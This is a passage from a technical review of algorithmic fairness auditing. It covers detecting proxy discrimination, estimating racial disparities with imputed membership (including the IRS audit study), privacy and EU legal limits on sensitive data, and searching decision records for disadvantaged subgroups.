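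In simulated data where a group made up 20% of people, Sharma concentrated its members in one tenth of an input's range, where 83% of people were members. The correlation was 0.02 and the classifier score was 0.52, both close to what an irrelevant input would produce. The local statistic averaged 0.78, far above the group's 20% share but below the 0.83 threshold, so an auditor would usually have cleared an input exactly as revealing as B = 19 is meant to allow.

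Results on the Adult census data show how the test treats groups of different sizes:

- **Domestic service as an occupation:** 94% of the 242 people were women, so the test flagged it as a proxy for being female. The classifier score was 0.50.
- **Birth in the Dominican Republic:** 20% of the 103 people were in the racial category "Other", which makes up 0.8% of the data. The test flagged it, although four in five of these people were not in the group.
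- **Marriage to a civilian spouse:** 89% of the 22,379 people were men, but men are two-thirds of the data, so the implied Bayes factor was only 3.8 and the test did not flag it.

Two flagged regions with equally strong evidence can therefore differ greatly in potential harm. It would help to report the number of people in each region and the group's share of them, as well as the Bayes factor.

If membership is imputed, the estimated shares are too low in regions where the group is concentrated. Suppose the imputation gives every true member a probability of 0.9 and every non-member 0.1. A region where 95% of people belong to the group will have an average of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the test would miss it at a threshold of 0.95. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold to 0.86 to compensate. This works only if the imputation is equally accurate in every region. It fails for postcode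 when the imputation uses people's addresses, because the auditor would partly be testing postcode against itself.

Sharma also accepts that the test considers one input at a time, so it would clear both inputs in the earlier coin-toss example.

### Checking whether the model uses the input

In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each weight, or coefficient, shows how much the output changes when that input rises by one unit. A small coefficient doesn't always mean the model makes little use of the information in that input, because inputs that carry the same information can share the weight between them. Tschantz gives the example of two inputs that are always equal. Ridge regression, a common method that discourages large coefficients, gives each a coefficient of 0.5, though either would get 1 on its own. Lasso, a method that pushes coefficients towards zero,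 may drop one of them, and a small change in the data can change which one it drops. If a lender's model includes both postcode and average local income, the coefficient on postcode may be tiny even though the model depends heavily on where people live.

Many models have no coefficients to read, but an auditor who can run the model can still change one input while holding the rest fixed. Repeating this for many applicants shows how often the input changes the model's output and by how much.

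This intervention isolates the input's influence inside the model, so it misses how inputs affect one another before they reach the model. Suppose a model uses local house prices but not postcode. Changing the postcode while holding the house price fixed has no effect, and an auditor would conclude that the model does not use location. If the auditor let the house price change to match the new postcode, the output would change too. Tschantz calls this the total effect and points out that an input can have either kind of effect without the other. For example, a model might raise its output for one input and lower it equally for a second input that always rises with the first. Changing the first input alone would alter the output, but the two effects cancel in people's actual results.

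Changing one input alone can also describe an applicant who could not exist, such as someone with a city-centre postcode and rural house prices. The model has learned nothing about such applicants, so its output for them is weak evidence of how it treats real ones.

### Causal graphs

To let other inputs change along with the proxy, an auditor needs to know what the proxy causes. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They keep the protected attribute separate from its proxies, because nobody can run an experiment that changes a person's race, but it is possible to change the name on an application. Under their definition, a model does not discriminate through a proxy P if its outputs R have the same distribution whatever value one sets P to:

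P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The "do" means that someone sets the value from outside, and everything the proxy causes then changes too.

They work through a case with one proxy P and one other input X. Group membership A affects both, and the proxy also affects X:

X = αA + βP + noise

R = λ₁P + λ₂X

Setting P to a value p adds (λ₁ + λ₂β)p to the output. The effect is zero only if λ₁ = −λ₂β.

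Suppose that living in postcode B lowers a person's credit score by 20 points, perhaps because the area has few bank branches, and that a lending model adds one point to its output for each point of credit score. Deleting postcode from the model sets its weight, λ₁, to zero, but the output for residents of B is still 20 points lower because of their credit scores. To cancel the effect, the model has to take postcode as an input and add 20 points for residents of B. Deleting a proxy removes its effect on the output only if the proxy does not affect any remaining input.

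The two groups remain unequal after the correction restores the 20 points, because the output still contains αA, the effect of group membership on credit scores by other routes.

The figure of 20 is also hard to estimate. Comparing average credit scores in the two postcodes would give the wrong answer, because different groups live there and group membership affects credit scores in other ways. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore caution against the common shortcut of regressing an input on the proxy and keeping only what is left over.

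People can also disagree about the graph itself. In the 1970s, Berkeley admitted women at a lower rate than men overall, because women applied more often to competitive departments. Within departments, it admitted women at a slightly higher rate. This clears the university of discrimination only if one accepts choice of department as an innocent explanation. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable accepted in this way a resolving variable, but the graph doesn't show which variables should count as one.

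Data alone cannot always show whether a model discriminates. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two worlds that produce identical data. In the first, group membership affects a qualification, the qualification determines the outcome, and the best possible model uses only the qualification. In the second, the best model adds group membership to a different measurement, and the sum happens to equal the qualification. If the qualification counts as a resolving variable, the model is acceptable in the first world and discriminatory in the second. Because any statistic computed from the data would be the same in both worlds, the auditor has to defend the causal graph with outside knowledge of how the inputs came about.

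### Searching for proxies made of several inputs

In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) search for proxies formed from many weak inputs. They define a component of a linear model as any combination of its inputs' contributions to the output, with each contribution kept in full, in part or not at all. A component's association is the square of its correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. A component is a proxy if both exceed thresholds that the auditor sets, and they advise against thresholds much above 0.05.

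There are infinitely many mixtures, so the method uses optimisation to find the most influential component whose association is above the threshold. A faster approximate version never misses a proxy, but it exaggerates influence, typically by three to four times in one of the paper's datasets. It therefore raises false alarms, though the auditor can check any component it returns by calculating its association and influence exactly.

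In one experiment, a model predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 census and police variables, after those that measured race directly were removed. The strongest single input had an association of 0.73 with the communities' racial make-up. A combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85, and its influence on the model's predictions was 0.34. Removing one input made little difference, because the others could form a proxy that was nearly as strong. The predicted crime rates were also more strongly associated with race (0.65) than the actual rates were (0.48).

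The results differed sharply for the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Yeom and colleagues could not run the real model, so they trained a linear copy that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. In the copy, components whose association with race exceeded about 0.04 had little influence. When the researchers treated gang membership as a justified input, no remaining component had an association above 0.033. They took this to suggest that much of the proxy use came from that input. This result clears the model of proxy discrimination only if the police's gang records were sound, which the method does not check.

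The search works only for linear models. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) takes a logical approach that can in principle handle other kinds of model. For each decision, the method finds a minimal set of facts about the person that guarantees the result whatever the other facts are. It then checks whether everybody in the data who fits those facts belongs to the same protected group. In the German credit dataset, one man's approval followed from his age, savings and loan duration, and from his being single and borrowing for a car. Sex was not on the list, but the data contained no single women borrowing for a car, so the explanation applied only to men.

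Sonna and Grastien's conclusion that the approval was biased seems hasty. The dataset contains no single women buying cars, but by their own definition of an explanation, the model would approve a single woman with the same details. Their check is better suited to finding combinations that deserve a closer look than to proving discrimination.

### Whether the input predicts anything within each group

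An input may reveal group membership and influence the output, yet still be in the model for a good reason. Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination depends on why the input is useful, and Sharma attributes a similar definition to Federal Reserve economists. An auditor can test this by checking whether the input still predicts the outcome among people of the same group. The usual method is to fit one model without the protected attribute and one with it, then measure how much the input's coefficient shrinks when the attribute is added.

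In the previous section's car insurance example, women made up 80% of drivers who work part-time and 40% of those who work full-time. Working hours made no difference to claim rates within either sex. Suppose instead that full-time workers drive more, which adds one percentage point to their yearly claim rate whatever their sex.

| Share who claim each year | Part-time | Full-time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
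| Men | 10% | 11% | 1.0 |
| Women | 6% | 7% | 1.0 |
| All drivers | 6.8% | 9.4% | 2.6 |

Only 1.0 of the 2.6 points comes from driving more. The other 1.6 points, or 62%, arise because full-time drivers are more often men. Upstart's web page *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* calls an input a proxy if its predictive power is "attributable mostly" to its correlation with a protected class. By that definition, working hours would count as a proxy. But if driving more added 2.0 points instead of 1.0, sex would account for 1.6 of 3.6 points, or 44%, and working hours would no longer count, even though men would still pay just as much extra for being men.

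Sharma objects that this check needs records of the outcome and ties the finding to one prediction task, so the same input can be a proxy in one model and not in another. Differing between models may be right, because the genetic test in Tschantz's sickle-cell example legitimately predicts the disease but would be a suspicious input in a hiring model.

Biased records are a bigger problem. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, living there will predict rearrest among both Black and white residents, so neighbourhood will pass the check even though it predicts police activity. The choice of algorithm also matters. When the input and the protected attribute are closely correlated, ridge and lasso can split the coefficient arbitrarily between them.

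### A measure from insurance pricing

*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) turns the conditional check into an amount of money for each customer. The method estimates the expected cost of insuring a man and a woman with the same characteristics, and the probability that someone with those characteristics is a woman. A price that leaves out sex is the average of the two costs, weighted by that probability.

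Changing a characteristic can therefore affect the price in two ways. The direct effect is the change in expected costs with the probability of being a woman held fixed. The proxy effect is the change in that probability multiplied by the difference in cost between women and men. For a driver who moves from part-time to full-time work, the proxy effect is

(0.40 − 0.80) × (6 − 10) = 1.6 points

and the direct effect is 1.0, which matches the table. The proxy effect is zero if the characteristic says nothing about sex, or if men and women with the same characteristics cost the same. For a numerical input such as age, the researchers use derivatives, which measure the effect of a very small change. For categories, they add up the effects along a path from one category to the other.

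The same two estimates give what insurance researchers call a discrimination-free price, which uses the overall share of women for every customer. If women are 60% of the insurer's drivers, part-timers' prices would be based on a claim rate of 7.6% and full-timers' on 8.6%. The one-point difference comes entirely from full-timers driving more.

Abootalebi and colleagues tested the measure on two real insurance datasets and found only weak proxy effects for sex. In one, a motor portfolio, women's expected claim costs were about 33% lower than those of otherwise similar men. Age was the best predictor of sex but still a poor one, so its proxy effect was small. When they altered the data to strengthen the link between age and sex about tenfold, the proxy effects grew about tenfold too, as they should.

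One suggested check is to look more closely at customers for whom one extra year of age changes the price by more than 1% and the proxy effect is more than 20% of the direct effect. Both conditions are needed because a proxy effect that is large relative to the direct effect harms nobody if the price change is negligible. Some customers in the altered data met both conditions.

The other dataset had about 172,600 customers and eleven categorical inputs, which predicted sex with a classifier score of 0.62. The researchers changed one characteristic at a time for 1,000 customers. The median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%. Customers in one influential category tended to claim less but were also more likely to be women, who claimed slightly more in this dataset. The category's proxy effect therefore worked against its direct effect and slightly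 narrowed the price difference between the sexes.

These results suggest that proxy effects for sex can be too small to matter in some insurance portfolios. That may not hold for race in a segregated city, where the inputs might predict group membership far better. The motor study predicted sex from age alone, so it could not have detected a proxy made of several inputs. The method also requires records of both sex and claims, which many companies cannot link.

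### Removing, adjusting or keeping an input

Developers usually remove an input that an audit identifies as a proxy. The main worry is that the model will become less accurate, but the loss may be smaller than it appears during development. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm serving as an independent monitor of Upstart's lending, trained a baseline model on the company's loans and an alternative that left out certain inputs to reduce disparities for Black borrowers. On loans from the same years as the training data, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, after the training period, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it beat the baseline on two of five subsets.

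The monitor interpreted this result cautiously because it had used some later data to decide which inputs to remove and had no repayment records for applicants whom Upstart turned down. Even so, the experiment is a reason to test removing inputs on later data before concluding that it would make the model too inaccurate.

Removing a proxy is less effective than it seems. In the crime data, dozens of other inputs could replace the one removed, and in the bank branch example, deleting postcode left its whole effect on credit scores in place. An auditor should therefore run the tests again on the retrained model, ideally including a classifier that predicts group membership from all the remaining inputs.

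Developers can sometimes make an input less revealing instead. Length of credit history helps predict repayment, but a history of forty years also reveals that a person is not young. A lender could cap the figure at, say, fifteen years, which removes the most revealing values but still distinguishes short histories from long ones.

Sharma generalises this idea with a small model that calculates a correction for each person from the other inputs and adds it to the proxy. Training lowers the group's highest share in any region while keeping the corrections small. Data on group membership is needed only during training. In simulations, every input that had failed the local test passed it after adjustment, and adjusting the more predictive inputs preserved between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that would have been lost by removing them.

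Sharma also tried the method on Californian census data, where low education was a weak proxy for the racial category "some other race". People in that category were 12% of the sample and at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. One version of the adjustment reduced the category's highest share to between 14% and 24% and kept 51% to 89% of the benefit of including education, depending on how strongly the method penalised large corrections.

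These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the final model also receives the inputs used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original values. The adjusted input reveals less on its own, but the inputs together contain as much information about membership as before. Capping avoids this weakness because it destroys the information. Sharma acknowledges that the method addresses only single inputs, and that it is unsettled whether the law allows developers to use membership data this way.

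Some inputs are worth keeping even though they strongly predict membership in a protected group. Credit scores differ between racial groups, but lenders still consider them acceptable because they are clearly related to repayment. To defend keeping such an input, a lender needs evidence that it predicts repayment within each group, a record of who approved its use and why, and an estimate of how much it contributes to the gap in approval rates between groups.

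Checking each input for proxies is not enough, because a model can produce disparities even when no input is found to be a close proxy. In its reports on Upstart, Relman Colfax found no quantitative evidence that any variable acted as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but it did find disparities in approvals for Black applicants.

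## Estimating gaps between groups when membership was never recorded

To find a disparity like the one in Upstart's approvals, an auditor must know or estimate which applicants belong to which group. If the organisation never recorded this, the auditor has four options. The auditor can ask people, which measures the gap directly if enough of them answer. A statistics office that already holds the information can link it to the decisions, which also measures the gap directly, but only for people whose records match. If neither is possible, the auditor can estimate membership from names and addresses, which gives a single figure that may be too high or too low. Finally, the auditor can calculate a lower and an upper bound for the gap, which is less precise than a single figure but can hold under weaker assumptions.

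### Asking people or linking their records

The main problem with asking people which group they belong to is that some do not answer. In the loan example, the lender approved 54% of the first group and 36% of the second. Suppose it surveys all 1,000 applicants after the decision, and only 40% of the refused applicants in the second group reply, compared with 80% of everyone else. The auditor would see approval rates of 54% and 53%, so the 18-point gap would almost vanish. The auditor would still have a warning sign, because 54% of the people who replied got a loan, compared with 27% of those who did not reply. Asking before the decision avoids this problem, as long as the answers stay hidden from the person or system that makes it.

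A small survey can also mislead by chance. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending among people on parole in Georgia. In one test, the model labelled Black people as future reoffenders more often than white people, by 7 percentage points. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the opposite direction, as did 25% of samples of 500. Part of this variation came from retraining the model for each simulation.

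A statistics office that links records can give the auditor a table for each group instead of data on individuals. Each table shows how many of the model's positive and negative predictions were right and wrong. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables to assess a model for detecting fraud in childcare benefits.

The office can also protect individuals with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count, controlled by a parameter called ε. In the version Zaccour and colleagues tested, the typical error in a count is 1/ε people, so about 2 people when ε is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05. An error of 20 could ruin a count of 50 but hardly affects a count of 5,000. They found that an ε of 0.05 gave reliable results for samples above 5,000 people, while a sample of 1,000 needed about 0.5.

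An auditor can learn from tables only what they thought to ask for, so tables are poorly suited to finding out why a gap exists. Linking can also be legally impossible. Earlier researchers had matched US tax data to census records on race, but legal and institutional constraints prevented Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) from doing the same, so they imputed race in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*.

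### Imputing membership from a name and an address

The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines two kinds of census data: how people with a given surname describe their race, and where people of each race live. Bayes' rule combines them most simply as odds:

odds of membership = odds from the surname × (share of the group living in the area ÷ share of everyone else living there)

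Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a group, which gives odds of 7 to 3 that the applicant does too. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 20,000 of the group's members and one in 10,000 of everyone else, so the address halves the odds to 3.5 to 3. This lowers the probability of membership from 0.7 to 3.5 / 6.5, or about 0.54.

Elzayn and colleagues added first names, which earlier research had found more informative than surnames for identifying Black Americans. A first name multiplies the odds by another factor, calculated in the same way.

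Multiplying the factors is correct only if names and addresses are independent within each group, meaning that members with a particular surname are no more likely than other members to live in a particular neighbourhood. Elzayn and colleagues call this a strong assumption that probably fails in practice. If members with the most distinctive names cluster in the same neighbourhoods, the calculation counts some of the same evidence twice and the probabilities become too extreme.

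An auditor who knows the true membership of some people can check for this by testing whether the probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 54% of the people given a probability of 0.54 should belong to the group. The method is also limited to groups that names and addresses can reveal, so it would be of little use for disability.

### Why the same probabilities give different gaps

The simplest way to use the probabilities is to assign everyone to their most likely group, so the applicant with a probability of 0.54 counts as a full member. Another is to weight people by probability, so the same applicant counts as 0.54 of a member and 0.46 of a non-member. A third, which Elzayn and colleagues call the linear estimator, is to fit a straight line relating outcomes to the probabilities and take the difference between its values at 0 and 1.

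Suppose the auditor of the loan model knows only where people live. Four in five residents of postcode A belong to the first group, as do one in five residents of postcode B, so the auditor assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 of belonging to it. The table shows four ways the lender could have approved 54% of the first group and 36% of the second, a true gap of 18 points in every row.

| Effect on the chance of approval | Likeliest group | Weighted | Straight line |
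|---|---|---|---|
| Living in A adds 30 points; group makes no difference | 30.0 | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| Being in the first group adds 18 points; postcode makes no difference | 10.8 | 6.5 | 18.0 |
| Living in A adds 15 points and being in the first group adds 9 | 20.4 | 12.2 | 34.0 |
| Living in A subtracts 10 points and being in the first group adds 24 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.3 |

The top row shows the original example, where the model uses only postcode and approves 60% of applicants in A and 30% in B. Assigning everyone in A to the first group and everyone in B to the second gives a gap of 30 points, which is much too high. Weighting gives 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54% for the first group and 36% for the second, a gap of 18 points, which is exactly right.

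In the second row, the decisions depend on group membership itself, perhaps because loan officers meet the applicants and favour the first group. Both postcodes contain a mix of groups, so their approval rates are only 10.8 points apart. Assigning people to groups now understates the gap, and weighting understates it further.

Let p be the number of points that living in A adds, and g the number that being in the first group adds. The first group's members are 60 percentage points more likely to live in A, so the results are:

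- True gap = g + 0.6p
- Likeliest group = p + 0.6g
- Weighted = 0.6p + 0.36g
- Straight line = 1.67p + g

Assigning people to their most likely group therefore overestimates the gap by 0.4 × (p − g), or underestimates it if postcode matters less than group. Weighting underestimates the gap by 0.64g, so it is right only if the groups fare equally well within each postcode. The straight line overestimates it by about 1.07p, so it is right only if postcode makes no difference within each group.

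These figures are specific to the example, but Elzayn and colleagues derive general formulas for large samples. If Y is the outcome, B is true membership and b is the imputed probability, then

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

straight-line estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the top formula is positive if members get the outcome more often than non-members with the same probability of membership. The covariance in the formula below it is positive if, among people in the same group, those with a higher probability of membership get the outcome more often.

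### When two wrong estimates bracket the truth

If both covariances are positive, weighting underestimates the gap and the straight line overestimates it, so the true gap lies between the two estimates. In the third row of the table, the estimates are 12.2 and 34.0 points. If both covariances are negative, weighting overestimates the gap and the straight line underestimates it, so the true gap is still between them.

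Bracketing fails when the covariances have opposite signs. In the last row, living in A hurts applicants while belonging to the first group helps them. The estimates are 2.6 and 7.3 points, both far below the true gap of 18 points.

The auditor cannot tell from the imputed data alone whether the signs match. In the third row, the auditor would see that the lender approved 55.2% of applicants in A and 34.8% in B. Those figures fit equally well with a lender that considers only postcode, for a true gap of 12.2 points, and one that considers only group, for a true gap of 34.0. To check the signs, the auditor needs a sample of people whose membership is known. The formulas also assume that the probabilities are calibrated, and the same sample can help correct them if they are not.

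### Racial disparities in US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues used this method to study which taxpayers the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects for audit. The IRS does not record race or use it in choosing returns. The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black on about 148 million returns for 2014. The IRS had audited about 780,000 of these returns. The researchers used addresses to place people in census areas of typically 600 to 3,000 residents. For 27% of returns, a first name, surname or address was missing from the reference data, so they used the remaining information.

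According to the weighted estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. Together, the estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

The researchers checked the signs of the covariances by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where voters report their own race. The IRS had audited Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same imputed probability, and it had audited people with higher imputed probabilities more often than others of the same race. Both covariances were therefore positive, as bracketing requires.

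Registered voters in one state may not resemble taxpayers in general, but the signs stayed the same when the researchers reweighted the sample to match the US population. Voter records from six other states gave similar results. The estimated gap also changed little when the researchers imputed race from addresses alone, which avoids the assumption that names and addresses are independent.

The upper bound is less secure for some subgroups. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Among people who did not claim it, the estimates were only 0.10 and 0.18 points, but the researchers could not determine the sign of one covariance. In the North Carolina data, the true gap for this group was slightly larger than the straight-line estimate. The researchers give similar warnings about married couples who file jointly and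 claim the credit, and about people with higher incomes. An auditor who has checked the signs for a whole population should therefore check them again for any subgroup before reporting its range.

The researchers also used randomly selected audits to simulate other ways of choosing which credit claimants to audit. Choosing claimants to find the most overclaimed credits led to more audits of Black claimants than of others, while choosing them to find the most underpaid tax of any kind led to fewer. As with the employer who defined a good worker as one who is rarely late, the choice of what to predict can create a gap even when the model has no data on race.

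### Tighter bounds from a small sample of known labels

An auditor can still calculate bounds on the gap without making assumptions about the covariances. A method by Kallus and colleagues allows for every way of assigning people to groups that is consistent with the data. On the tax data, its bounds were too wide to show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) extends the bracketing method to error rates. The extended method needs known labels for a small part of the data. Meta, for example, began working with the survey company YouGov to ask users, outside its platforms, about their race after it settled a US government lawsuit over housing advertisements.

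The researchers trained models to predict who would vote in the 2016 election in six southern states whose voter records include race. For each state, they took 150,000 voters and treated the race of all but 1,500 as unknown. They used the 1,500 to check the signs and the full sample to calculate the bounds. Allowing for sampling error, their bounds and those of Kallus and colleagues always contained the true gap, but the new bounds were 3.8 times narrower on average and up to 5.5 times narrower. The older bounds ran from about −50 to +50 points, too wide to show which group was worse off.

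The improvement was smaller on the COMPAS reoffending data, where the bounds were 1.69 times narrower on average and 2.04 times narrower at most. The test set had only 1,226 people, and the researchers used the true race of half of them.

Much of the advantage comes from having labels, which the older method does not use in this way. An auditor with 1,500 labelled voters could ignore the imputed probabilities and compare the two groups directly. If a quarter of the voters were Black and the model predicted that about half of each group would vote, the margin of error would be roughly 6 points either way, which may be enough to detect a large gap. Bracketing is more useful when the expected gap is small and the imputed probabilities are good. But if the sample is too small to establish the signs of the covariances, the auditor should not rely on the narrower range.

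### Audits with some labels missing

When an organisation has recorded membership for only some people, an auditor can test how much the missing labels matter by hiding some of the known ones and checking whether the audit's conclusion changes. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) shows why this test needs a baseline.

Tomar simulated audits on four prediction tasks based on US census surveys. Each audit compared five ways of training or adjusting a model and recommended one, usually the one that left the smallest gap between groups. Hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of cases, while rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. Each setting that kept at least some labels changed the recommendation less often than a rerun did.

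Recommendations changed more often than in the baseline only when the audit had no group labels at all. They then changed in 60.2% of cases, but this figure overstated the change because, without labels, two of the five methods produced exactly the same model as ordinary training. The audit broke these ties alphabetically, so it often recorded a change of method when the model was identical. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

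This does not show that missing labels are harmless, because Tomar hid labels only when training and adjusting the models and used all of them to measure the gaps. The experiment therefore did not test for the kind of error in the survey example, where missing replies hid almost the whole gap. The baseline was also generous, because each new seed changed the sample of people as well as the random steps in the audit. A rerun on the same people would probably change fewer recommendations.

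Auditors still have a strong reason to report a baseline. If an audit estimates a gap of 4 points and reruns give anything from 1 to 7, readers need to know that range. Tomar proposes that audits also disclose how many people have no recorded group and whether some groups are more likely to be missing. New York City already requires published bias audits of automated hiring tools to state how many people fall into an unknown category.

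### Synthetic data hides disparities

To protect privacy, an organisation may offer an auditor synthetic data, artificial records generated to resemble the real ones. Zaccour and colleagues tested four generators on the Georgia parole data and on census data about public health insurance in New York. They produced 100 synthetic samples of each dataset with each generator, then compared the gaps in these samples with those in the real data.

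Whenever the real data contained a disparity, the synthetic data understated it. One generator, PrivBayes, made the groups look equal no matter how large the true gap was. The other three preserved some of the difference between a model with a small gap and one with a large gap. But in the tests with large gaps, less than 1% of the estimates from each generator with tabulated results fell within the range that the real data supported.

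A likely reason is that generators reproduce the most common patterns and lose unusual records, which more often belong to minorities. A synthetic dataset can match the overall approval rate and the size of each group while weakening the link between group membership and approval, which is what the auditor wants to measure. Finding no gap in synthetic data is therefore almost no evidence that the real data has none. Tables of real counts with added noise are a much better way to protect privacy.

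The plain-language summary of *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) recommends taking any disparity seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data usually make gaps look smaller. But in the paper's experiments, the audit exaggerated the gap when the model treated the groups almost equally and values were missing mainly from the disadvantaged group's records. It makes sense to check where values are missing before treating an estimate as a minimum.

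### The privacy objection to imputing race

Imputing a person's race creates sensitive information that the person never chose to share. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) sets out several objections. Imputation uses more personal data than asking does, because the auditor has to process names and addresses to infer one attribute. It also takes away people's control over how others classify them. Some critics compare it to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from faces, because it treats identity as something an outsider can predict.

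One reply is that lists of people's actual race are more dangerous than lists of names and addresses if they leak or are misused. Governments have used population records to persecute racial and religious groups. Someone who stole a file of names and addresses would still have to guess each person's group, and would often be wrong. Papageorgiou finds this argument persuasive on the risk of misuse, though it is somewhat weaker if the organisation stores the imputed probabilities next to the names.

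Some discrimination depends on how others perceive a person. If a landlord rejects applicants whose names sound foreign, estimating ethnicity from names may capture the harm better than asking applicants to report their ethnicity.

An auditor can also reduce the intrusion by deleting each person's probability after computing the totals, because a weighted estimate needs only the sum of the probabilities and the sum of the outcomes for each group. Nobody then has a reason to treat the applicant with a probability of 0.54 as a member of the group. The objection about control remains, because the calculation still happens without the person's involvement. But refusing to impute membership would leave many disparities undetected in organisations that hold no records, and the people those disparities harm also have an interest in finding them.

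### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so auditors can usually process them under the ordinary data protection rules.

Imputing ethnicity does not avoid the prohibition. Papageorgiou argues that an imputed ethnicity counts as sensitive data even if it is wrong, because data protection law covers opinions about people as well as facts. Surnames and postcodes can also become sensitive data when somebody uses them to infer ethnicity. The EU's Court of Justice has held that data count as sensitive if they can reveal sensitive information indirectly. Some scholars would also require the inference to be reliable, but the Court has set no threshold for reliability.

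The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, such as companies that develop hiring software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences.

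Processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. European data protection authorities had asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep that standard, as the National Law Review reported. The organisation must also meet all of these conditions:

- **Other data are not enough:** It cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
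- **Security:** It limits reuse of the data, applies up-to-date privacy protection such as pseudonymisation, and controls and documents access.
- **No outside access:** It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them access it.
- **Deletion:** It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- **Written reasons:** It records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

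The results from Zaccour and colleagues can help an organisation show that synthetic data would not be enough. Their success with noisy tables might weaken that argument, but somebody has to process the real labels to produce those tables.

Read literally, the ban on outside access would stop a company from giving its sensitive records to an independent auditor. The company could instead run the auditor's calculations itself and share only the group totals, but the auditor would then have to trust that the company ran them correctly.

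It is less clear whether the law prefers asking people or imputing their membership. Papageorgiou explains that under the earlier exception, an organisation must choose the least intrusive method that it can reasonably carry out and that works about as well as the alternatives. The new article keeps the same strict necessity test. Asking people gives more accurate labels, so a company that can easily ask its current applicants will find it hard to show that imputation is necessary. For old records of people it can no longer contact, imputation may be the only practical method.

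Article 4a permits this processing but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty under the AI Act to look for bias in their data, but the article explicitly creates no obligation for anyone else covered by the exception to test.

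## Searching decision records for disadvantaged groups nobody listed

An auditor must already have a group in mind to estimate a gap. Without one, the auditor can search a table of past decisions, with one row per person, for sets of people who fared unusually badly.

Checking one attribute at a time can miss discrimination against combinations of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical model that approves all Black men and white women and refuses all Black women and white men. If the four groups are equally common, the model approves half of each race and half of each sex, so it passes separate checks for race and sex.

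A rule can require each yes-or-no attribute to be yes, require it to be no, or ignore it, so *d* attributes produce 3^*d* rules. Ten attributes give 59,049 rules, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

An auditor cannot demand equal treatment for every possible set of people, because any model that makes mistakes is "unfair" to the set of people it gets wrong, as Kearns and colleagues point out. Auditors have to limit the search to groups they can describe without knowing how the model treated them, and account for how many groups they test.

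### False alarms in a large search

Suppose three inputs divide applicants into 160 cells, and the decisions have nothing to do with any of them. If the auditor tests every cell at the usual 5% level, about eight will look significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of getting no false alarms is 0.95^160, or about 1 in 3,700.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A gap in any one cell then counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.03%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests at 5% or less. However, the auditor also misses more real gaps. If the overall refusal rate is 20%, a single test on a cell of 100 people can flag a gap of 8 points, but with the correction the gap must be about 14 points.

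The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with *k* × 5% / 160. The auditor then flags every cell up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. The tenth-smallest p-value is compared with 0.31% instead of 0.03%.

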